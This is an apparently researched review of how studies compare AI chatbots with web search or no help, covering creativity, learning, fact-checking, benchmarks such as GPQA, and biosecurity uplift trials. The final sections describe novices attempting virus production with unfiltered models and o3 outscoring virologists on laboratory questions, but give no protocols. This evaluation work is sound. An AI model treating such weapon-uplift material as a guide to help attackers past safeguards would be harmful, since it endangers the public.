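People who need an original idea are less likely to be held back by a lack of information. Lee and Chung (2024) asked adults to solve creative problems with ChatGPT, with web search or with no assistance. The problems included choosing a gift for a teenage niece and finding a use for an old tennis racket, according to Rice Magazine's *ChatGPT's Creative Side*. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the original data from all six experiments and got the same results. Raters judged responses produced with ChatGPT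 to be more creative, by between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen response from the ChatGPT group would beat one from the comparison group about 59% of the time. At 1.88 standard deviations, it would do so about 91% of the time. Because the tasks differed as well as the control groups, this range doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's advantage over no assistance could have come from a search engine instead. But the finding that ChatGPT helped doesn't depend on denying the control group a search engine.

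A search control equalizes access to information, but ChatGPT also gives people finished ideas, and in these experiments they seem to have added little of their own. Lee and Chung found that raters scored ChatGPT's ideas about the same whether or not people had modified them. For one experiment, Prochazka and colleagues used response time as a rough measure of effort and found no relationship between it and the creativity of what people submitted. The experiments therefore come close to comparing ChatGPT's ideas with people's ideas.

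The answer can also depend on whether researchers judge ideas singly or together. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch studied ideas for a toy made with a brick and a fan. Participants used ChatGPT, their own ideas, or their own ideas combined with web searches, and 94% of the ideas from the ChatGPT group had overlapping concepts, according to Axios (*Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*, 2025). ChatGPT may therefore be more useful to a company that wants one good toy than to one that wants twenty different ones. Neither a search control nor a no-assistance control would reveal this if raters only scored each idea separately.

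In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with an LLM, with a search engine or unaided. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions. They wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), and researchers interviewed them after each essay.

The unaided group had the strongest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, followed by the search group and then the LLM group. People's sense of owning their essays followed the same order. On these measures, a study without a search group would have exaggerated how much of the effect was specific to the LLM, because searching also lowered connectivity and ownership compared with writing unaided.

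The LLM group was significantly worse than the search and unaided groups at quoting from essays they had just written, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. So looking things up probably wasn't the main problem. People who search still have to write the sentences, whereas Kosmyna and colleagues describe the LLM group's third essays as mostly copied and pasted.

All of these results are fragile because the groups were small. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even at the usual 80%, a comparison of two groups of 18 can reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation. The critics also take the lack of a significant difference in quoting between searchers and unaided writers as a sign that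 search did no harm, but groups this small could easily miss moderate harm.

The EEG findings are the least secure. Stanković and colleagues report that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for multiple comparisons. The LLM group also had stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands, so the ordering of the groups is less consistent than the summary suggests. And weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or a shift of attention rather than less thought.

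For a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who had used the LLM now wrote unaided, and their connectivity was weaker in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement. They did not include the search group in this session, so it is unknown whether three sessions with Google would have had the same effect.

### Practice that lasts

The two controls in *Althea* lead to different conclusions about what people learn from AI fact-checking. One AI arm gave people a written verdict with its sources, and the other guided them through the evidence. In the "Random News" control, people read unrelated news and then judged claims without having checked them, while people in the "Self-search" control checked claims themselves. Everyone judged claims again about ten days later, without the AI. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

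| | Random News | Self-search | AI verdict | AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 59.1% | 73.2% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| New claims, ten days later | 61.4% | 77.1% | 60.8% | 58.7% |

In the first session, the group given the AI verdict scored 24.9 percentage points higher than Random News and 10.8 higher than Self-search, so searching alone would have produced more than half of the gain over Random News. Ten days later, on claims that nobody had seen before, the verdict group scored 0.6 points below Random News and 16.3 below Self-search. The guidance group scored 2.7 and 18.4 points below. Compared with Random News, the passive control, AI help left no lasting skill but did no detectable harm, though AI users missed the improvement seen in Self-search, the active control.

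That second conclusion is important but uncertain, because the Self-search arm has serious problems. The researchers added it later, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other arms. Only 45.8% of its 321 participants returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other arms. Those who returned may have been unusually good at the task.

Dropout alone could explain the result only if the people who left the Self-search group would have scored very poorly. For the whole group to have averaged 60.8%, the same as the returning members of the verdict group, those who dropped out would have had to score about 47%, well below people who had never practised checking. The researchers' own worst-case analysis also left Self-search ahead of both AI arms. But neither calculation accounts for the lack of random assignment.

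The researchers kept no logs of the sources the Self-search group consulted, so it is also unclear what the group did. The researchers invited participants to use any websites, tools or strategies they normally would, which doesn't rule out chatbots, and some people interviewed earlier had turned to chatbots when asked to check claims on their own. The comparison may therefore be partly between one AI system and another that participants chose for themselves.

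In the first session, Self-search did better than Random News, whereas Aslett and colleagues found that searching raises belief in false articles. *Althea* used claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, so an authoritative answer was usually available, while most of Aslett and colleagues' participants searched within two or three days of an article's publication. The Self-search group also received advice on checking and comparing sources. How well a search control group performs can therefore depend on which claims researchers choose and what they tell participants to do.

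### Harm from AI or from ready answers

Kosmyna and colleagues' fourth session had no search group, which illustrates a wider problem in research on whether AI weakens people's abilities. If people do worse after using a chatbot than after working alone, the cause could be something particular to AI or simply having a ready source of answers.

The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues raise this question about persistence as well as skill. People could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who lost access to the chatbot skipped 20% of the remaining problems, compared with 11% among the controls. In the better-controlled second experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, began with 201 people. Those who lost the chatbot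 answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the controls answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

The controls in all three experiments worked without outside help. Liu and colleagues connect their findings to research on cognitive offloading, the use of outside aids such as calculators, written notes and search engines to reduce mental work. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they are capable of. Both explanations could apply to an answer key at the back of a book, although a chatbot can answer far more kinds of question.

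The way people used the chatbot fits this broader explanation. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the controls, who had worked alone. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted answers may have been less motivated from the start. Still, this is the result one would expect if copying answers lowers performance.

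Adding two arms, one with an answer key and one with a search engine that has no AI features, would help settle the matter. If people with the key later gave up as often as people with the chatbot, the harm would not be specific to AI. If people with search did as well as people who worked alone, the effort of finding an answer might protect them. If they did as badly as people with the chatbot, a school that banned chatbots but allowed Google would gain little.

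The experiments that compared no help, search and AI give mixed evidence on whether the problems are specific to AI. In the data-privacy study, scores on the first task fell between the quiz and the later test by 17.1 points in the ChatGPT group and 11.3 in the Google group, while scores in the other two groups barely changed. This suggests that quick access to answers leads to some forgetting with either tool, though neither group ended up below the students with no tools. The quoting results in the essay study suggest a problem specific to LLMs. *Althea* also points to AI, but through the comparison with the weakest design. None of the three studies tested whether people give up sooner.

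### When a no-assistance control is right

Whether a group is a no-assistance control depends on what its members could use while learning, not on whether they took the final test unaided. In the data-privacy study, the ChatGPT, Google and textbook groups all took their quizzes unaided, but none was a no-assistance control. If students would otherwise have learned from a textbook, the textbook group is the relevant comparison, even when the final exam is closed-book.

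Sometimes the alternative to using an AI assistant is working alone, as when a teacher would otherwise have pupils solve fractions by themselves. That teacher needs to know how the assistant compares with no help. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions and reading comprehension matter even though machines can handle them, because pupils need these skills before they can learn algebra or critical reasoning.

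A no-help control is also the right one for measuring how much a smuggled chatbot helps a cheater in a closed-book exam. Honest candidates have no tools, so the cheater's advantage is the chatbot's total effect, which a search control would understate. If the exam allowed web search but banned AI, search would be the right control.

The strongest reason to include a group with no assistance is to measure dependence. If chatbots and search engines weakened a skill equally, a study comparing only those two groups would find no difference, and researchers could detect the loss only by adding a group that kept practising unaided. They still need the search group to find out whether chatbots weaken skills more than the tools they replace.

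A no-help control works best over short periods. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and they tested people immediately afterwards, so they could not see whether the effects build up or fade. Finding out would take months. Researchers can reasonably ask someone to solve fractions without help for 15 minutes, but few students would go a whole term without looking anything up.

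## AI in place of a search engine

To measure the effect of replacing a search engine with a chatbot, researchers give each group one of the tools and no access to the other. The comparison shows which tool works better for people who use only one.

The design doesn't show how people would do with both tools. It also removes the easiest way to catch a chatbot's mistakes, because participants who doubt a reply are not supposed to look it up elsewhere. Few people face this restriction outside an experiment. The results apply most directly to people who could check a chatbot's replies but don't, and to organizations that provide one tool and block the other.

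### Speed and accuracy

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people in the United States to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which answered in prose without links. The researchers wanted to compare the two kinds of answer without also testing the effect of holding a conversation, so the tool could not refer back to earlier questions.

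People with the GPT-3.5 tool took about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for searchers. On the first four tasks, they chose correctly 95% of the time and searchers 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. The model often gave the cargo space of one of the vehicles, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that task, 47% of the GPT-3.5 group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the searchers.

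On that task, people's choices followed the tool's replies. Of the 51 people in the GPT-3.5 group, 30 asked a single question. The 23 of them who got a wrong reply all chose the wrong vehicle, and most had pasted the question word for word from the instructions. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got correct replies and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong reply tried rewording the question or checking a single measurement. Afterwards, the group rated its tool as reliable as the people using search rated theirs.

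Which tool is more accurate overall therefore depends on the share of misleading questions. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the two tools would tie if about 6% of questions were as misleading as the fifth task. In the experiment the share was 20%, which gives an average accuracy of about 86% for the GPT-3.5 group and 92% for the searchers.

The researchers set that share themselves, so the average doesn't estimate how often chatbots mislead shoppers. The searchers also faced no equivalent trap, since no task was chosen for having wrong top search results. Such traps do exist. Aslett and colleagues found that people who pasted a false headline into Google usually got back at least one unreliable news site. A trial with a trap for each tool would be a fairer comparison. Even so, the fifth task is good evidence that people will accept a fluent wrong answer when nothing on the screen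 contradicts it.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help. LLMs assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text as they write, and a low probability can be a sign that a figure is unreliable. These probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used the older GPT-3 and divided 120 new participants among three versions of the tool. One highlighted in red any measurement with a probability of 50% or less, another also highlighted the more probable ones in green, and the third had no highlighting. On the misleading task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

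The experiment favoured highlighting because the researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the true measurements for every question except the first in the final task, so anyone who noticed a red figure and asked again was likely to get a correct reply. In ordinary use, the second reply may repeat the mistake, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong number. The experiment had no search group, so it can't show whether an LLM with highlighting matches search. The searchers' 93% in the first experiment suggests that it doesn't, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and participants.

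A chatbot that searches the web might make fewer errors of this kind. Simmich (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, tested one with 97 adults in Queensland. They read five scenarios about people in rural areas and completed eight tasks involving Australian health services, such as finding a nearby mental health centre. The 47 people in the AI group used the free version of Microsoft Copilot, which retrieves live web pages before it replies. The other 50 used Google in a private browser window. Google had launched AI summaries in Australia a month before recruitment began, but at that time it showed them only to people who were signed in.

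The Copilot group scored an average of 68.2% across the tasks, and the Google group scored 65.9%. The Copilot group did clearly better on two tasks. In that group, 84% named the service that handles aged care applications, compared with 58% of the Google group, and people listed 4.7 of six eligibility criteria for a travel allowance, compared with 3.4. The Google group did better on the three tasks that asked for a phone number, an address or contact details, but each of those differences could be due to chance. Copilot may be better at compiling a list of conditions and worse at finding exact local details, but this trial was too small to confirm that.

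The scoring probably helped Copilot, because participants gained points for correct information and lost none for errors. The typical Copilot user wrote 158 characters per answer, compared with 65 for the typical Google user, and so had more chances to include something correct. However, Simmich chose Copilot because it was free and needed no account, and every paid AI search tool was substantially more accurate in preliminary tests, so the near tie applies only to one weak product. The study also didn't track which pages people opened, and some Google users may have seen AI summaries after all.

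### What people learn

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun propose that people learn by finding and combining sources, so those who read an LLM's summary gain shallower knowledge, even if the summary contains the same facts. They tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

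*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first three experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. Because Google and ChatGPT may have given people different facts, the second experiment showed both groups the same information. Its 1,979 participants typed one query and then saw prepared results, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary. The third, on healthy living, compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overviews, so that both groups used the same company's product.

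Across the experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and varied less between people. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes a separate test in which 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had done their research rated the LLM-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy. The difference persisted when the summaries came with live web links.

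The second experiment is the most informative of these because it shows that the format of the results matters even when the facts don't change. But the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so some who wrote thin advice may have known more than they bothered to write down. A closed-book test would help show how much they knew.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) did use a test, after a much longer period of study. They asked 80 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, and to keep a diary of how they did it. Half were to use ChatGPT, and half were to use Google and add "-ai" to every query to remove the AI summary. At the end, the Google group averaged 12.9 out of 17 points on the test and the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6.

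The result is weak evidence that Google was better. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished, so the groups compared may have differed despite random assignment. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.9 points worse with ChatGPT to 0.4 points better.

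Results on individual questions may show what went wrong. Before the study, about 60% of each group could interpret a certain nutrition label. Afterwards, 95% of the Google group could, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had not seen examples of real labels, which people browsing the web would probably have found. However, the researchers compared small groups on many questions, so a few large gaps are likely to appear by chance.

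A much larger study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), found no clear difference between the tools. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with either a chatbot that couldn't search the web (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine without AI features. Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19.

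Each participant researched only two of the four topics. The other two showed how much people's ratings would have shifted anyway, which largely solves the problem that a tie may mean that neither tool worked. With either tool, researching a topic raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones. (Searching raised belief in false articles in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, but those mostly concerned fresh news, not long-running issues.)

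The claim that chatbots work "as effectively" goes slightly beyond the evidence. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, researching a topic improved people's judgment of true and false statements by 0.26. The tools differed by 0.02 in the chatbots' favor, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range on both sides, so the results don't establish that the tools are equivalent. They are compatible with anything from a chatbot disadvantage about a third as large as the benefit of doing the research to an advantage half as large.

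Luettgau and colleagues also report that chatbots instructed to flatter or persuade users still matched search. Their experiment, on another 1,711 people, compared these chatbots with ordinary GPT-4o and had no search group, so the comparison with search is indirect. The persuasive chatbot's instructions also required it to use only accurate information, which a real propagandist might not require.

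Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found an advantage for AI. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. The AI group started with ChatGPT, Wikipedia and the college library already open, and could also open Google or anything else. The control group had Google, Wikipedia and the library, and was not allowed to use AI. The trial therefore comes closer to measuring the effect of adding AI to the web than of replacing search with AI, although the groups also differed in that the AI group had to open a search engine themselves.

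On a closed-book test straight afterwards, students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the controls, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). These figures cover everyone in the AI group, although about 30% never used AI. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking them reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules at the second test.

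The following table sets out what people in each trial could open, and how long they spent.

| | AI group | Search group | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 tool without links | Bing-based search engine and linked pages | Participants chose; AI group took half as long |
| Simmich | Copilot, which searches the web | Google in a private window | Five minutes per scenario suggested, not enforced |
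| Melumad and Yun, first experiment, in Hedrih | ChatGPT | Google | AI users spent less time |
| Mittal and colleagues | ChatGPT | Google with "-ai" added | At least ten minutes a day |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, without web search | Search engine without AI | 17.9 minutes with AI, 19.8 with search |
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT, Wikipedia, library and any other resource | Google, Wikipedia, library and other resources except AI | Up to 35 minutes; nearly equal |

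Differences in study time may explain part of the disagreement about learning. Contractor and Reyes distinguish between how long people study and how much they learn in a given time. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, AI users stopped sooner, and that alone could have left them knowing less. At Middlebury, both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes, and the students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. AI could therefore help students learn in a class that works for a fixed period but hinder people who stop as soon as they have an answer. Confirming this would require a trial that randomly varied both the time limit and the tool.

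Access to the web may also help explain the conflicting results. Middlebury students could check ChatGPT's answers on the web if they doubted them, while Mittal and colleagues' participants were told to use the assigned tool. The studies also differ in their topics, tests and participants, so no single difference accounts for the conflict.

### How the outcome changes the ranking

A single trial can favour either tool, depending on whether the reader cares more about speed or accuracy. In the SUV experiment, given its mix of tasks, the GPT-3.5 tool would save roughly three hours over 100 decisions but cause about seven extra mistakes, or one for every 26 minutes saved. That trade-off might be acceptable when picking a film, but probably not when buying a delivery van.

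People don't reliably prefer the tool that gives them more accurate results. The GPT-3.5 group rated their experience 4.4 out of 5 and the search group rated theirs 3.1, although half of the GPT-3.5 group had picked the wrong vehicle. In the Australian trial, Copilot did at least as well as Google on average, but people were more willing to adopt Google and found it easier to learn.

Measuring retention can also reverse the ranking of groups. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and identified a small group of students who had the chatbot do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of the controls, a larger advantage than any other group of AI users had. When the students wrote unaided on the same topic a week later, they scored slightly below the controls. A researcher who collected only the first essays would have concluded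 that delegating to ChatGPT works best. The group was only 9% of AI users, about six students, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so the reversal illustrates the risk of collecting only the first essays but doesn't reliably measure its size.

The search group almost always uses a wider range of sources than the AI group. In Mittal and colleagues' study, 44% of the Google group's diary entries described casual browsing, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT group's. Google users reported checking a fact against another source in 19% of entries, and ChatGPT users in 3%. Google users also reported choosing information based on the credibility of its source in 31% of entries, while ChatGPT users never mentioned doing this.

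Part of that gap comes from the design. A Google user can check a page by opening the next result, but a ChatGPT user has to leave the assigned tool to find a second source. A replacement trial therefore probably underestimates how often chatbot users would check things outside the trial. Reading more sources is also useful only if it makes people more accurate. It protected the searchers from the 4Runner mistake, but it can also lead people to unreliable sites.

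Researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading ranking by measuring several outcomes and naming the main one in advance. For a tool that people will use to learn, the main outcome should be their scores on a delayed test taken without the tool. For shopping or finding a clinic, accuracy and time matter more than whether people remember the answer later.

### Models compared with people who can search

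Some studies have a model answer questions alone and compare its score with that of people who have a search engine. Because nobody uses the AI in these studies, they don't measure the effect of replacing a search engine with it, though their results can look as if they do.

In the Australian trial, Simmich pasted the scenarios into Copilot without further guidance, and it scored 58.2%, ten points lower than the participants who later used it. The participants may have asked better questions or checked the sources, but Copilot could also have improved in the two months between the tests. In other settings, people might do worse with a model than the model does alone, for example if they leave out necessary details.

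*GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (Rein, Hou et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, highly educated in other fields, answered 34% correctly, even though they spent more than 30 minutes on the average question and could use anything on the web except LLMs. The researchers therefore called the questions "Google-proof".

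Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed at random, the clever non-experts worked out only about 12% of the answers after searching for half an hour, while the experts worked out 53%.

AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The non-experts scored about 22% on it, which is worse than guessing, but selecting questions that people got wrong automatically lowers their score, so this isn't evidence that the web misled them. If three people guessed at random on a long four-choice test, their average on the questions that at most one of them got right would be about 17%. The original 34% is therefore a better estimate of what a search engine can do for non-experts, and comparing a model's Diamond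 score with the 22% exaggerates its lead over them.

A GPT-4 system scored 39% on GPQA in 2023, slightly above the non-experts who had used search. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on GPQA Diamond, where the experts had scored about 81%. Leading models now score so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes them.

The human score on GPQA also depends on how long people search. Suppose that every half hour, non-experts work out 12% of the answers they don't yet have, and that they guess on whatever remains at the end. They would score 55% after two hours and 73% after four, which is above the experts' 65%. Real searchers might give up or run out of leads much sooner, but a half-hour test can't measure how far they would get. Someone with a week to solve one problem has a very different baseline from someone with 40 questions to answer.

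Baseline scores also depend on how skilled the searchers are. A physicist looking up a chemistry question can read a scientific paper and recognize a plausible equation, which most people can't. The GPQA non-experts probably did better than the general public would, and worse than a chemist from a neighbouring specialty. Describing a baseline as "people with Google" is therefore too vague without specifying who searched and for how long.

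The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, gave the search engine to the experts instead. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about solving problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. OpenAI has since released much more capable models.

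The virologists averaged only 22.1% partly because the marking was strict. Each question lists several statements, and a person earns credit only by selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only about 24% of the time, if the judgments are independent. The low average therefore doesn't show that virologists are wrong about most things in their field. The model was marked the same way, so its lead is real, but the size of the lead in percentage points depends on the format.

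This comparison is more demanding than GPQA's because the humans had both training and search. It is good evidence that o3 knew things about laboratory practice that specialists could not readily recall or look up. It doesn't show that o3 could replace a virologist, who can repeat a failed experiment or look at the cells again the next day. It also doesn't show how much a novice would gain from o3, since novices may not know what to ask, may not recognize a wrong reply, and may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one. To measure that gain, researchers have to give novices the model and see what they can do with it.

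## AI added to ordinary internet access

Researchers who study whether AI could help someone build a weapon usually compare two groups with internet access, one of which also has an AI model. The comparison measures how much the model helps beyond internet access alone. AI companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

### The marginal-risk argument

Attackers can use the scientific papers, textbooks and instructional videos online whether or not a company releases a new model. The release therefore changes the danger only by what the model adds to them, often called its marginal risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this reason for comparing a model with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet.

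The other comparisons would not measure what a chatbot adds to the internet access an attacker already has. A trial with a no-assistance control would count every fact the chatbot repeats from an online encyclopedia as part of its benefit. A replacement trial would measure the effect of giving up Google for a chatbot, but an attacker can use both.

Comparing people who have AI and internet access with people who have only internet access is a sound way to measure what AI adds, but a trial can only approximate the conditions of a real attack. The internet-only group represents a determined attacker, and if its members search less effectively than an attacker would, AI looks more useful than it is. Volunteers may put little effort into searching, and they often have only hours, while an attacker would have months. Giving both groups the same deadline doesn't solve this, because time limits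 can favour a chatbot over search.

A very hard task causes the opposite error. Suppose AI triples the chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5%. A trial with 75 people in each arm would probably record at most one success in each, and the researchers would report no difference. Yet the increase could matter a great deal if success means a mass-casualty attack.

These trials also pay everyone to attempt the task, so they can't detect a model's effect on how many people try. Outside a trial, difficulty puts people off, and a model that makes a project look feasible might lead more of them to attempt it.

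Critics also question the choice of participants. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more than AI help for novices and will come first. If so, a trial of novices could find no effect while the more serious risk grew.

Some claims require a broader comparison than ordinary internet access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* equates significant uplift with capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". Comparison with an internet-only control group can't establish that by itself, because the group's members may not use other companies' chatbots. The result also depends on which year's internet the control group uses.

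### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest test of this kind in a physical laboratory, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers supplied goals and equipment but no instructions.

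The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The study also included a pipetting warm-up and a final measurement task. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
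| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The main result is based on the nine people who completed all three core tasks: 5 of the 76 controls (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with LLMs to 7 points better. This rules out the 15-point gain, from 12% to 27%, that subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, but not a doubling of the controls' success rate. The researchers calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

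The evidence of a benefit is strongest for cell culture. The success rate was 68.8% with LLMs and 55.3% without, and the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +29 percentage points. People with LLMs also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference by the researchers' one-sided test. But participants knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending, so random assignment gives less assurance that these subgroups were comparable.

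After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far into a task also counts as a success at every earlier step.

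Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM. Much of the work involved handling equipment and judging by eye whether cells were healthy, which a video can demonstrate. People with LLMs searched the web less than the controls but still often used videos. If the trial had replaced the internet with a chatbot, the LLM group would have lost those videos, and LLMs might have appeared to hurt performance.

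Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Participants who used the LLMs more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence about the models' value because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The control group's results are useful in themselves because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory, as a co-author of the trial notes in writing for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. More than half of the controls learned to grow human cells using only the internet, well above expectations. The co-author also cautions that the trial measured both what the models could do and how well people used them. Novices who are slow to learn how to use a model may gain less from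 it than a determined attacker would.

### Written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. The control group could search the internet. The other participants had several LLMs, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

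The headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so it was about three and a half times as high. The gain of roughly 12 percentage points is still large.

Members of the LLM group could evidently also use ordinary search, since the questionnaire after each task asked them when they "had to use an internet search instead". This is not obvious from the description of the group. The study therefore measured the effect of adding an LLM to ordinary search, as Active Site did.

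Only a few people produced most of the data. Ten people without science backgrounds answered about 200 written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Most questions had only two respondents. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the longer coding problems, usually one each. Alternating lets researchers compare each person's results with and without LLMs, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting LLMs, which could have increased their gains.

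On the Virology Capabilities Test, controls with internet access alone scored 5.1% and people who also had LLMs scored 27.7%. The test's strict marking keeps scores low, but random guessing on a question with five statements would still succeed about 3% of the time, so searching seems to have helped these novices very little. In that case, the effect of adding LLMs to internet access was close to their total effect, and a no-assistance control group would have produced nearly the same estimate.

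The LLM group did no better than the controls on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, averaging 53% to the controls' 58%. Everyone who worked on it received the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the LLMs' advantage, because nobody had to find the paper. Only about 15 people did this problem, so the result is uncertain. If the explanation is right, part of the LLMs' benefit on the other sets came from finding the right source, and a good reading list would have helped the controls close some of the gap.

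### Why the two trials differ

The studies tested different abilities. In a written test, a participant can copy a correct answer from an LLM and get full credit. In Active Site's laboratory, participants had to carry out any correct advice by hand, often over several days. The models also gave bad advice on some tasks. People with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the controls, but their requests were correct about as often.

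Zhang and colleagues' results show how much scores on a written test depend on the model. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the best LLM working alone scored 49%, while novices with LLMs scored 25%. The novices would have scored higher by copying that model's answers, an option laboratory participants did not have.

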